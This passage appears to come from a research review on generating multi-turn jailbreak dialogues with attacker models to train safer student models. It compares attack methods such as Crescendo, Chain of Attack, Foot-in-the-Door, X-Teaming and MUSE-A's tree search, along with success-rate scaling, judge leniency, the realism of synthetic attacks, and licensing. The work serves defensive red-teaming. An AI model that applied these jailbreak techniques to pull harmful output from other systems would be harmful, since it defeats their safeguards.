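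Fewer tries save money only if the developer needs enough dialogues. If a prompted attacker succeeds with probability $p_0$ and a trained one with probability $p_1$, training saves $1/p_0 - 1/p_1$ attempts per successful dialogue. With a training cost of $T$ GPU-hours and $h$ attempts per GPU-hour, training pays for itself after

$$D = \frac{T\,h}{1/p_0 - 1/p_1}$$

successful dialogues. Take NVIDIA's 720 GPU-hours for $T$ and an invented rate of 200 attempts per GPU-hour for $h$. X-Teaming averaged 37.3% across the 12 targets and the trained attacker 81.5%, which puts the break-even point at about 99,000 dialogues. Against Claude Sonnet 4, where the rates were 9.5% and 71%, it drops to about 16,000.

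On these assumptions, training an attacker would never have been worthwhile for a dataset as small as SafeMTData (1,000 dialogues). For a dataset the size of XGuard-Train (about 30,000), it would have been worthwhile only against a target as resistant as Claude Sonnet 4. The estimate is rough because a multi-turn attacker would probably cost more to train than NVIDIA's, and a prompted attacker may require fees for commercial models.

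Prompting also suits a team whose seed goals change often. NVIDIA's trained attacker gained only 8.5 percentage points on new kinds of goals. The untrained model already did fairly well with a detailed prompt that named a specific example and a disguise. Improving those prompts takes hours instead of days, and the team can see immediately whether a change helped.

The calculation no longer applies when prompted attackers stop finding anything, since no number of retries will then fill the dataset. OpenAI saw signs of this when it gave GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 the same ten tasks, each of which was to trick a coding assistant into leaking data. The two models progressed at a similar rate on the easier tasks, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks. A team can check for the same pattern by giving its prompted attacker more attempts at the goals it has failed so far. If some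 of the extra attempts succeed, the team can keep prompting.

If they don't, fine-tuning on a few hundred good multi-turn conversations is a cheaper next step than full reinforcement learning. The examples should be as long as the dialogues the team wants, to avoid the drift seen in *ADVERSA*.

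## Does a stronger attacker produce better safety data?

A stronger attacker gets harmful answers for more of the seed goals, so it fills a dataset faster. A student doesn't necessarily learn more from each dialogue, though. There is good evidence about what makes an attacker succeed, but much less about whether the most successful attacks are the most useful for training.

### How much does the attacker's ability matter?

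Panfilov and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison of attacker models discussed here. The 2026 revision of their study tested 22 attackers against 29 targets, for more than 600 pairs. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench goals, and the best attempt counted. None of the attackers refused the task, so the results mostly reflect skill.

More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Social-science scores predicted success best, perhaps because steering a conversation depends on understanding people. Changing the judge affected which attempts the pipeline selected but not the attacks themselves. A better attacker will therefore probably strengthen the attacks more than a better judge would, although the judge still determines what enters the dataset.

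Panfilov and colleagues define the capability gap $\delta$ as

$$\delta = \text{logit}(a) - \text{logit}(t), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $a$ and $t$ are the attacker's and target's benchmark scores, written as fractions. Their median line then predicts the attack success rate (ASR):

$$\text{logit}(\text{ASR}) = 1.73\,\delta - 0.79$$

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Capability gap | Predicted ASR |
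|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.62 | +0.90 | 68% |
| Equal to the target's | Equal to the attacker's | 0 | 31% |
| 0.62 | 0.80 | −0.90 | 9% |

An attacker as capable as its target has well under a 50% chance of success, even with 25 attempts. An attacker would need to score about 0.72 to succeed on half the goals against a target that scores 0.62.

The gap greatly affects how many attempts each success takes. An attacker that uses all 25 attempts on every goal makes about 280 attempts per successful goal at a 9% success rate, compared with about 37 at 68%.

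A developer with a small student may not need an especially capable attacker, because the target can be small too. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.62 after Panfilov and colleagues removed its refusals, and the released Qwen2.5-7B scored about 0.45. The line predicts 60% success when the 72B model attacks the 7B model. It predicts 33% when the attacker is a Qwen2.5-7B without refusals, which is still enough to build a dataset.

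### Where the line is a poor guide

Some early Llama models didn't fit the trend, so a target's ability isn't the only factor. Results in *MUSE* suggest that safety training matters a great deal. Its attack, MUSE-A, succeeded on 36.0% of HarmBench goals against Llama-3-8B and 78.5% against Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size. It also succeeded more often against Llama-3-70B (44.5%) than against the smaller, less capable Llama-3-8B.

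Results on newer targets are just as uneven. Zhang and colleagues tested their strongest attack on 21 models, including eight pairs of a smaller and a larger model from the same family and generation. The larger model was harder to jailbreak in five pairs and easier in three. Differences between developers were much bigger. The attack succeeded on 18.2% of goals against Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and on 63.5% against Gemini 3 Pro. Zhang and colleagues caution that commercial results like these may reflect filters around the model as well as the model itself.

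More capable models are often newer and may have had better safety training, so some of the fall in attack success against them could come from that training rather than from their ability. A developer who attacks a capable model with little safety training may therefore find it a much easier target than the capability gap alone would predict.

The line's predictions are also less reliable near the top of a benchmark. Raising a score from 0.90 to 0.91 changes its logit nearly three times as much as raising it from 0.62 to 0.63, so a handful of badly labelled questions could noticeably change the prediction. Frontier models from late 2026 are newer than the models used to fit the line, and many have additional safeguards. For those targets, the line is a reason to prefer a more capable attacker, but a pilot run is a much better way to estimate the success rate.

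### Method, budget and judge

A developer can also make an attacker stronger without changing the model. Zhang and colleagues compared five published attack methods on 159 HarmBench goals. Crescendo starts with a harmless message and moves gradually towards the goal, and Foot-in-the-Door relies on a series of small concessions. Chain of Attack prepares a sequence of messages that move closer in meaning to the goal. The other two methods were ActorBreaker and X-Teaming.

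Each of the five methods first ran with its own judge, the settings from its own paper, and up to 50 exchanges with the target. All five then ran with at most ten exchanges and three retries per turn, with no restarts, and an attack counted as successful only if three different judges agreed.

| Method | GPT-4o, own settings and judge | GPT-4o, equal limits and three judges | GPT-5, own settings and judge | GPT-5, equal limits and three judges |
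|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 67.3% | 24.1% | 18.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 44.7% | 81.1% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 19.5% | 35.2% | 10.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 59.8% | 56.6% | 25.2% |

Chain of Attack looks strongest against both targets under its own test conditions, but it falls well behind Crescendo and X-Teaming when all three are tested under the same conditions. Much of its apparent strength came from a lenient judge and a large budget. A developer with plenty of compute might accept the large budget, but the lenient judge would still be a problem because it overstates how often the attack succeeds.

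Zhang and colleagues then replaced three parts of Crescendo with their counterparts from the other methods: how it writes messages, how it repairs a rejected message, and how it decides whether to retry, restart or stop. Replacing how it writes messages lowered success substantially, while replacing the other parts made a more moderate difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Crescendo and X-Teaming may have done best because they write each message after reading the target's latest answer, whereas the other three methods prepare their messages in advance.

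CrescendoX, which combines Crescendo's messages with X-Teaming's repairs and control rules, beat both of those methods on 19 of 21 targets. Plain Crescendo did better on the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, so a method that is strong in general can still be the wrong choice for a particular target.

A good search can also compensate for an older attacker. The attacker in *MUSE* was Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored, a model from 2023. MUSE-A treats a conversation as a tree, in which each branch is a possible next message. It tries many continuations and returns to the branches with the highest value of

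$$\frac{Q}{N} + \lambda\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of times the search has tried a branch, $Q$ is how many of those attempts ended in success, and $N_{\text{parent}}$ is the number of visits to the point where the branches divide. The first term favours branches that have worked, and the second favours those that the search has rarely tried. The developer sets the balance with $\lambda$.

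With MUSE-A's search, Wizard-Vicuna succeeded on an average of 37.8% of HarmBench goals across five targets, compared with 20.9% for ActorBreaker and 13.9% for Chain of Attack. Asking Llama-3-70B the harmful question directly worked on 0.5% of goals, while asking it after a conversation that MUSE-A planned worked on 44.5%. The comparison is between methods, and some of MUSE-A's advantage may come from its larger search.

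Differences in budget and judging can easily look like differences between attacker models. ActorBreaker succeeded on 84.5% of goals against GPT-4o when Ren and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o as the attacker, but on only 19.5% in *MUSE*, which used Wizard-Vicuna. Wizard-Vicuna may have been a much worse attacker, but Zhang and colleagues lowered ActorBreaker's success rate from 64.8% to the same 19.5% by changing only the budget and judges.

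### When a high success rate means worse data

An attacker such as Foot-in-the-Door can look strong and still produce poor data. It succeeded on about 138 of 159 goals against GPT-4o when scored by its own judge. Only about 28 successes remained when Zhang and colleagues kept the same budget but required all three judges to agree.

A developer who had built a dataset with the original judge would have replaced 138 answers with refusals, but up to 110 of those answers may not have met the harmful goal. Some would still have contained partial help that the student shouldn't give, but others may have been harmless and needed no refusal.

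Requiring three judges to agree is strict, so 28 is probably an underestimate. But the judges disagreed more on some methods than others. Crescendo's success rate against GPT-4o fell only from 74.2% to 64.8% under the same check. Zhang and colleagues suspect that judges designed for one attack may overfit to it, because Chain of Attack's judge found less than half as many Foot-in-the-Door successes as Foot-in-the-Door's own judge.

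A developer can reduce this risk by choosing a judge that was not used to design the attack and by reading a sample of the successes. This is especially important for purpose-trained attackers.

### The case for training on hard attacks

A student learns more from a dialogue it would have handled badly. In a simplified version of fine-tuning, the student either refuses, with probability $p$, or complies. If $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the student's internal score for refusing, the loss and its slope are

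$$L = -\ln p, \qquad \frac{dL}{dz} = -(1-p)$$

If the student refuses a query 98% of the time, the slope is only −0.02, so training on that query hardly changes the student. At a 10% refusal rate, the slope is −0.90, or 45 times steeper. Blunt attacks therefore add little compared with successful ones, which reveal a weakness in the student.

However, this argument is about attacks that work on the student, but pipelines usually measure success against the target. An attack that beats a weakly protected target may be one the student would refuse anyway. A pipeline that keeps only successes may also discard attacks that failed against a robust target but would have worked on the student.

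The results in *MUSE* fit this explanation. *MUSE* generated training dialogues with Llama-3-8B as the target, starting from goals in the BeaverTails dataset, then fine-tuned three student models. It compared standard preference training with its own version, MUSE-D, which also trains on risky earlier turns in the conversation. The table shows the percentage of HarmBench goals on which each attack succeeded.

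| Student | Training | Chain of Attack | ActorBreaker | MUSE-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | As released | 11.0 | 14.0 | 36.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Standard preference training | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | MUSE-D | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | As released | 11.0 | 13.0 | 44.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | Standard preference training | 3.5 | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | MUSE-D | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
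| Qwen2.5-7B | As released | 39.0 | 57.0 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard preference training | 20.0 | 38.5 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MUSE-D | 16.5 | 14.5 | 47.5 |

MUSE-D cut MUSE-A's successes by 96% against Llama-3-8B, which had also been the target when the training attacks were generated. The reduction was 88% against the larger Llama and 39% against Qwen. Attacks that exposed Llama's weaknesses may have missed many of Qwen's. The smaller reduction could also be because Qwen started out more vulnerable, or because a different model wrote the answers in the training pairs. Still, a developer who can use a copy of the model being trained as the target has good reason to do so.

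Training on data from MUSE-A also protected the students against the two weaker attacks. For Qwen, MUSE-D removed 75% of ActorBreaker's successes, a larger share than it removed of MUSE-A's. This is the best evidence in these results for training on strong attacks, because it suggests that learning to resist a strong attack can also protect a model against weaker ones.

The support is limited, though. Nobody in the study trained a student on ActorBreaker's dialogues and then attacked it with MUSE-A, so the protection might carry over equally well in that direction. Wizard-Vicuna also appears to have written the messages for all three attacks, in both training and testing, so the students may have learned to recognise that model's phrasing. But in the comparison by Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, neither SafeMTData nor XGuard-Train gave the Qwen student much protection against the other dataset's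 attack.

How a developer uses each attack may matter as much as how strong it is. MUSE-D labels an earlier turn as high-risk if a large enough share of the attack's continuations from that turn succeed. For example, if six of ten continuations succeed, the risk is 0.6. The student then learns to prefer a safer answer at that turn, before the conversation becomes openly harmful. Switching Qwen from standard preference training to MUSE-D, without changing the attacker model, lowered ActorBreaker's success rate from 38.5% to 14.5%.

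### The case for many varied attacks

A strong attacker may keep exploiting the same weakness. A student model could learn less from a thousand dialogues that all use one tactic than from a few hundred easier ones that use twenty. In SafeMTData, adding more samples of the same kind brought little extra protection, which is consistent with this.

*MUSE* provides some evidence about what narrow data leaves out, because it also tests the MUSE-D students on single-message attacks. For Llama-3-8B, the success rate of the prompt-refining method PAIR fell from 9.5% to zero, and the rate for attacks in other languages fell from 80.0% to 42.5%. But the rate for CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code, fell only from 27.5% to 26.0%. For Qwen, the rate for attacks in other languages was 75.0% before training and 75.5% after.

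A more capable attacker writing the same kind of conversation would probably not have solved that problem. The student needed some examples with code or other languages, which even a mediocre attacker could have written. A developer who knows what kind of attack a dataset is missing can therefore improve it more cheaply by adding that kind than by buying a stronger attacker.

Variety can also make an attacker stronger, because an attacker with several approaches can switch to another when one fails. Developers therefore don't necessarily have to choose between variety and strength. MUSE-A introduces related topics, breaks the request into smaller questions, or asks from a different perspective. Removing any one of these three approaches lowered its success rate against Llama-3-8B on HarmBench goals from 35.8% to between 29.1% and 30.7%.

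But more plans don't guarantee more varied dialogues. Zhang and colleagues compared X-Teaming's messages, which start from separate plans, with Crescendo's, which follow one fixed strategy with some randomness in word choice. They scored how similar the messages for each goal were across repeated runs, so a higher score means less variety. Against GPT-4o, the separate plans made X-Teaming's opening messages more varied than Crescendo's (0.772 versus 0.811), but most of the difference disappeared across all turns (0.809 versus 0.815).

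Crescendo also needed fewer full runs to reach a high success rate, although X-Teaming eventually reached a similar rate. A developer who can do only a few runs might therefore do better with one good strategy and random sampling than with a long list of characters and settings. The similarity scores measure meaning only roughly and can't show whether two dialogues exploit the same weakness.

Very strong attacks have another disadvantage, which blunt attacks don't share. The more closely an attack resembles an ordinary conversation, the harder it is to teach the student to refuse it without also refusing ordinary users. If a nurse and an attacker could plausibly send the same five questions about a medicine, training the student to refuse at turn 5 teaches it to refuse both.

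A developer can pair hard attacks with harmless conversations that begin the same way, so that the student has to learn where they diverge. The developer also needs to test the student on such harmless conversations. The helpfulness tests in *MUSE* cover mathematics, knowledge, difficult science questions and general conversation, and none of them measures how often a student refuses sensitive but harmless requests. MUSE-D caused little or no loss on most of these tests, although Llama-3-8B's conversation score fell from 7.14 to 6.71.

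### What would a fair test look like?

For multi-turn jailbreaks, none of the works discussed here varies the attacker model while keeping the seed goals, target and student the same. Zhang and colleagues don't train a student, and *MUSE* compares training methods with one attacker. The closest results come from Paulus and colleagues and *GPT-Red*, where defenders became more robust when their attackers were also learning. Those attackers kept adapting to the defender, so their attacks were both stronger and better matched to its current weaknesses. The results can't show which of these helped more.

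The three versions of Qwen2.5-14B that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested would make good attackers for a cleaner experiment: the released model, the one without refusals and the one trained to attack. They come from the same original model, so they should have much the same knowledge, but their success rates differ widely. Each could attack a copy of the same student, using the same goals, method, budget and judge. A single separate model would write all the replacement refusals, because differences in those refusals could hide the attacker's effect.

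The experiment needs two comparisons. The first gives every attacker the same number of attempts and trains a student on everything that results. This measures what a developer would get for a fixed amount of compute, including the stronger attacker's higher yield. The second trains each student on the same number of successful dialogues about the same goals, to measure whether a stronger attacker's dialogues are individually better.

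Matching the goals would leave many of them out. At the success rates from the AdvBench tests, the trained attacker would succeed on 900 of 1,000 goals and the one without refusals on 525, so they would share between 425 and 525. The shared goals would tend to be easier, and any advantage of the stronger attacker might show up mainly on the others. The researchers should therefore report results separately for the goals that only the stronger attacker completed.

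Researchers could test variety by adding student models trained on a mixture of attack methods, while keeping the total number of dialogues constant. If a mixture from a weaker attacker protected the student better than a single method from a stronger one, that would suggest variety matters more than attacker strength. Another useful condition would include failed attacks, which most pipelines discard, because they might help the student keep refusing after its first refusal.

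The test attacks should use methods and attacker models that were not used to make the training data. With 200 test goals, a difference between success rates of 30% and 20% is a little more than twice its standard error, so detecting a smaller difference would take more goals. Each student should also be trained several times, because fine-tuning results vary from run to run.

A developer could run a small comparison before choosing an attacker. SafeMTData produced most of its benefit with 500 samples, so training a student on a few hundred dialogues from each candidate might be enough to detect a large difference. If the students are about equally robust, the developer can choose the attacker that is cheaper to run and covers more of the seed goals.

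## Do attacker models write like people who mean harm?

Attacker models mostly don't seem to write like people who mean harm, although the best measurements come from harmless tasks. Safety data is realistic to the extent that its dialogues match the ones users will have with a deployed model. That includes the user's wording and mistakes, how quickly they get to the point, how long they persist after a refusal, and what they want.

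An attack can succeed often without resembling anything a real user would write. GCG, an attack that searches for character strings that make a model comply, often produces gibberish that hardly anyone would type. In *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), a study of jailbreaks from real chat logs, GCG succeeded on 89.9% of HarmBench goals against Vicuna-7B. Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRed*, tried four sets of plain harmful requests on eight models, and no set succeeded more than 8% of the time on any model, though real users may send requests like these every day.

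### Where the human evidence comes from

None of the public datasets discussed here consists of messages from people known to have meant harm, so researchers have to use substitutes.

For multi-turn attacks, the best substitute is Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, a dataset of 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, gave experienced red teamers up to 30 minutes per HarmBench goal to break specially defended versions of Llama-3-8B. Another person and GPT-4o then checked each apparent success. The conversations average 5.4 prompts. The model-written dialogues in SafeMTData and XGuard-Train both average 5.1 turns, so they are about the right length by this standard.

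But the dataset contains only successful attacks, so it can't show how people behave when one fails or how many give up after one refusal. The testers were also unusual. Most had tested at least three frontier models before release, and all were native English speakers with university degrees.

*WildTeaming at Scale* draws on a much broader group. The researchers took single-turn conversations from two large collections of real chats, kept those that a moderation filter flagged, and then kept the prompts that drew a harmful answer from a lightly safeguarded model. GPT-4 identified 105,438 uses of jailbreak tactics in the remaining 16,854 prompts, and the researchers grouped these uses into 5,688 distinct tactics. Because each conversation has only one user message, the collection provides no evidence about pace or persistence.

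*RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) uses 609 Korean dialogues between users and Luda, a social chatbot presented as a female college student. The users had posted the dialogues online as screenshots. Human annotators labelled 300 of them as casual conversation that didn't test the chatbot. The rest were 109 technical tests, 70 attempts to draw Luda into social controversies, 59 attempts to "tame" or date the chatbot, 51 cases of hate speech or harassment, and 20 attempts to extract private information.

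Few of those aims resemble a typical seed goal about weapons or fraud, so a developer who wants realistic aims has to change the seed goals, whichever attacker model writes the messages. The developer can't use RICoTA as a source of realistic errors, though, because a worker corrected the typos when transcribing the screenshots.

### How do human and model-written attacks differ?

The human prompts in *WildTeaming at Scale* contained an average of 6.26 tactics each. For three automated methods that write readable attacks, including PAIR, the averages ranged from 3.93 to 4.68. People apparently use more tactics per prompt than these methods do. Some people may have pasted in templates they found online, since a collection of well-known "Do Anything Now" templates averaged 6.57 tactics. Filtering may also have raised the human average by removing simple prompts that failed.

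Research on phishing suggests the opposite. *SoK* (2025), a review of model-written phishing, reports that models often combine a broader set of persuasion principles, while people rely more on a few, such as authority and scarcity. Both results can be right, because phishing messages target people rather than models. Together they give a developer little reason to assume that model-written attacks are generally simpler or more elaborate than human ones.

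*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) compared real jailbreaks with ordinary chats in a sample of about 104,000 conversations drawn from 2.2 million. It found almost no difference in complexity. The largest difference was in message length, with an effect size of 0.20, meaning a random message from one group would be longer than one from the other about 60% of the time.

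This result is better evidence about abusive users than about careful ones, which weakens it as an argument against elaborate synthetic attacks. The study counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if software rated both the user's and the model's text as toxic. It could therefore have missed someone who politely obtained instructions for a weapon and counted someone who traded insults with a chatbot as an attacker.

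Li and colleagues' testers beat an ensemble of six automated attacks by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points on three defences. The people could use many turns and the automated methods only one, so the gap isn't a fair measure of human skill. More interestingly, the defences ranked differently under the two kinds of attack. CYGNET resisted automated attacks better than RR, a related defence, but the human testers broke CYGNET more often. Different test conditions may explain part of this, because the automated results for CYGNET came from its developers. Still, Li and colleagues are right to warn against treating automated success rates as a proxy for human ones.

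In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), a study of how models respond to political topics, people compared real prompts, model-written prompts and prompts made from templates. They ranked the real prompt as most likely to be human-written 39.2% of the time and the model-written one 36.1% of the time. These prompts were not attacks, but the result suggests that developers won't learn much about how realistic messages are by quickly reading a sample. A student model might still detect patterns that people miss.

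### Do good assistants make poor imitation users?

Real users are often brief, vague and careless, while developers train assistants to give complete, orderly answers. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) tested whether an assistant can drop those habits when told to play a user. They also trained a model for the role, UserLM-8b, on 343,951 real conversations. It learned to predict the user's messages instead of the assistant's, given a general description of the user's aim and the conversation so far.

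| Measure | Real users | UserLM-8b | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's confidence that a person wrote the message | 90.2% | 80.2% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| Variety of words across opening messages | 94.0% | 94.6% | 74.4% | 81.3% |
| Words copied from the stated aim | 1.7% | 2.7% | 7.7% | 24.0% |
| Stays in the user's role | not measured | 94.0% | 38.9% | 63.3% |
| Keeps to its aim when offered a diversion | not measured | 94.7% | 71.0% | 78.1% |

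The prompts for GPT-4o and Llama asked for short messages, occasional typos and information spread over several turns. The detector still recognised almost everything these models wrote as machine-written, so prompting an attacker model to "write like a real person" probably won't be enough.

The last two rows are relevant to whether an attacker will persist. In the role test, the conversation partner said it didn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question and asked the simulated user for help. GPT-4o, playing the user, often tried to answer, as an assistant would. An attacker model with the same tendency might start helping the target or accept a harmless alternative.

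GPT-4o's conversations also varied too little in length. In simulated coding and mathematics conversations, it took an average of 4.0 to 5.4 turns depending on the task, while UserLM-8b took 2.1 to 6.7. So synthetic jailbreaks could have a realistic average length but still include too few very short or very long conversations.

Naous and colleagues' results support the claim that better assistants aren't reliably better at simulating users, but not their stronger claim that better assistants are worse at it. GPT-4o beat the smaller GPT-4o-mini on three of six measures and did worse on the other three. There is stronger evidence that assistant training itself causes problems. User models trained from a base model predicted real users' messages better than those trained from an assistant, which supports the earlier guess that a base model might write more like a real person.

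Studies of other tasks also find large gaps between simulated and real users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated customers were too wordy, uniformly polite and less accusatory than real ones. Customer-service agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, so the simulations made the agents look better than they were. UserLM-8b wasn't perfect here either, since it packed too many details, such as identification numbers, into its messages. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and found that they differed greatly from real users. Combining pairs of simulators with complementary behaviour was a first step towards closing the gap, which is a reason to try more than one attacker model.

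None of these studies gave the simulated user a harmful aim. UserLM-8b might make a useful attacker because its base model probably had no safety training. It was also trained on conversations from WildChat, a collection in which *WildTeaming at Scale* found jailbreaks. But it is a small model, and Naous and colleagues had to add guardrails to control noise in its output during longer simulations. It may be better at writing messages from a stronger model's plan than at running an attack alone.

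### What habits might each kind of attacker bring?

A prompted model with its safeguards in place will probably write attacks that are too polite and tidy. Researchers have measured both habits in simulated users with harmless aims, but not in attacks. The model may also use euphemisms, a milder form of the weakened requests described earlier, though this is conjecture and some real attackers use euphemisms too.

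None of the works discussed here measures how a safety-stripped model writes when it plays the attacker. People sometimes expect its messages to be blunt or full of threats and villainous speeches, but they may be just as tidy as the original assistant's, only more explicit. A developer could check by giving both models the same plans for harmless conversations and comparing what they write.

For purpose-trained attackers, there is a direct measurement. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, trained Gemma-3-27B to attack Llama-3.1-8B with single messages and tracked how closely those messages resembled real prompts. They first fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on real user prompts from ShareGPT, a site where people shared their chats. They then measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token and is higher when the text surprises the model.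 Their fidelity score is

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{real}}}{\text{PPL}_p}$$

where $P$ is the number of harm categories, $\text{PPL}_{\text{real}}$ is the perplexity of the real prompts and $\text{PPL}_p$ is that of the attacks in category $p$. A score of 0.5 means, roughly, that the attacks are twice as surprising as real prompts.

| Attacker | Harm categories covered | Attack success rate | Diversity | Fidelity |
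|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 64% | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Trained for success | 93% | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained for success and fidelity | 86% | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
| Trained for success, diversity and fidelity | 86% | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

An attack counts as a success only if it draws an unsafe answer five times out of five. A category counts as covered if more than 10% of the attacks in it succeed. Diversity is the average number of distinct topics among up to 1,000 successful attacks per category.

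Training for success alone made the attacks slightly less like real prompts. Hu and colleagues then added pairs of successful attacks and trained the model to prefer the less surprising one in each pair. This made its attacks more like real prompts than the prompted model's were, but lowered the success rate by about five percentage points. When they also removed near-duplicates from the training data, the attacker beat the prompted version on all four measures. A developer with the resources to train an attacker therefore doesn't have to accept odd-looking attacks to get successful ones.

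A high fidelity score means that an attack resembles a typical ShareGPT prompt. Those prompts are mostly ordinary requests, and people may write differently when they ask for something harmful. Bland, predictable writing can also score well because it has low perplexity. And the same GPT-2 model was used to select the fidelity training pairs and score the results, so the attacker may partly have learned to write text that this model scores highly. A separate detector or a comparison with human jailbreaks would be a better check.

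Asking the attacker to play an ordinary person is an easier way to add variety. In *PersonaTeaming* (2025), characters based on everyday users produced more varied prompts but a lower attack success rate than the baseline. A pipeline that keeps only successful attacks would discard many of those prompts, even if they were closer to what real users write.

### Does the student learn the style or the intent?

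If all the harmful examples share a style and the harmless ones don't, the student can reduce its training loss by refusing anything written in that style. The clearest test of this is in *WildTeaming at Scale*, which built WildJailbreak, a dataset of 262,000 prompts and answers, by having Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-4 rewrite plain requests, both harmful and harmless, using tactics from real users. One harmless prompt asks why left-handed people face discrimination, but wraps the question in code words and tells the model to ignore its existing rules.

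They then fine-tuned a Llama-2-7B base model on ordinary conversations with different parts of the dataset.

| Safety data used in training | Held-out WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | Human-written "Do Anything Now" attacks that succeed | Harmless jailbreak-style requests refused | Harmless plain requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% | 8.4% |
| Harmful requests only | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% | 10.0% |
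| Harmful and harmless requests | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% | 8.8% |

The student trained only on harmful requests looks almost perfect in the first column, but it refused more than half of the harmless requests written in the same style. It had apparently learned to treat the style itself as a sign of harm. A developer who tested only plain requests would have missed the problem, because the refusal rate on those hardly changed.

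That student also did much worse against the human-written attacks than the one trained on both harmful and harmless requests. Adding harmless examples went with better protection against jailbreaks from a different source, although it might be expected to weaken a model's defences. The harmless examples may have forced the student to pay attention to the request, but the full mixture probably also contained more safety data overall, which could account for some of the improvement.

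The 14.0% is also encouraging because a student trained on older public safety data, which included "Do Anything Now" prompts, gave in to 27.3% of these attacks. The student trained on model-written prose built on human tactics did better, so realistic tactics may matter more than realistic sentences. However, the datasets also differ in other ways, including the quality of their refusals. All of these tests used single messages, and none of the works discussed here makes the same comparison on multi-turn dialogues.

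A developer can look for stylistic artefacts before training by fitting a classifier to separate the attacker's messages from human ones. With equal numbers of each, the best possible accuracy is

$$a = \frac{1 + d}{2}$$

where $d$ is the total variation distance between the two kinds of message, from 0 if they are identically distributed to 1 if they never overlap. If a classifier reaches 80% on new messages, $d$ is at least about 0.6.

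The human and synthetic messages should cover the same topics. If the human ones are about fraud and the synthetic ones about weapons, the classifier will learn to tell the topics apart. Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks is convenient because most of it covers HarmBench goals, which a developer can also give to the attacker. Both sets also need the same formatting and similar lengths, and all messages from one conversation should go together into either the training or the test data. Even then, the comparison is between the attacker and a small group of professional testers.

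High accuracy shows only that the styles differ. To find out whether the student uses the difference, the developer can have the attacker write harmless conversations and compare how often the student refuses them with how often it refuses similar conversations written by people. If it refuses the attacker's more often, that would indicate that it is reacting to style. The developer should also test the student on human-written jailbreaks, since a student that relies on the attacker's style may miss harmful requests that lack it.

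Harmless conversations added to the training data should come from the same attacker as the harmful ones. If a model stripped of its safeguards writes all the harmful conversations and a polite assistant writes all the harmless ones, the student can get most answers right by recognising the writer.

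## What do licences and terms of use allow?

A developer may need four permissions to build safety data with an attacker model: to run the model as an attacker, to modify it, to train another model on its output, and to publish that output. Having one doesn't imply having the others. A licence to copy and modify a model's parameters may still restrict how people use the model, and a contract may limit what customers do with text they own. For example, in the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement, OpenAI assigns customers whatever rights it has in the output, but forbids them to use that output to develop competing models.

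The developer needs the relevant permissions for every model in the pipeline, because even a generous licence for the attacker doesn't cover the target's answers. XGuard-Train, for example, combines Qwen's messages with answers from three other models.

A customer who breaks a provider's terms isn't necessarily breaking the law, but the provider can close their account and might sue for breach of contract. Those terms mainly bind the people who accept them, so a stranger who downloads a published dataset may have no contract with the provider. Laws apply whatever the contract permits. In many countries, for instance, sexual material involving minors can be illegal even if a model generated it, and a research purpose may be no defence. Courts have rarely interpreted these contracts for synthetic safety data, so even a plausible reading of a clause may be wrong.

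### Commercial services

Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) have barred customers from using its models to produce training material for models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" its own. The ban covers labels, scores, rankings and corrections as well as text, and also selecting or filtering data. A GPT model that only judges the dialogues therefore raises the same problem as one that writes them. The ban also applies if customers generate data for somebody else to train on, or collect output during an evaluation and later use it for training.

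The policies don't define "substitute", but whether a student model counts as one presumably depends on what it is for. A general assistant sold in competition with ChatGPT surely would count, while a small research model that nobody deploys is harder to classify.

A safety filter may qualify for an exception. Under the May 2025 agreement, customers could use output to develop models that mainly classify data, provided they didn't distribute or sell those models. A company might therefore be allowed to train its internal filter, but not its chatbot, on the same dialogues. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates a newer version of the agreement to 1 January 2026. The current policies still mention a "Permitted Exception", but a developer would need to check how the newer agreement defines it.

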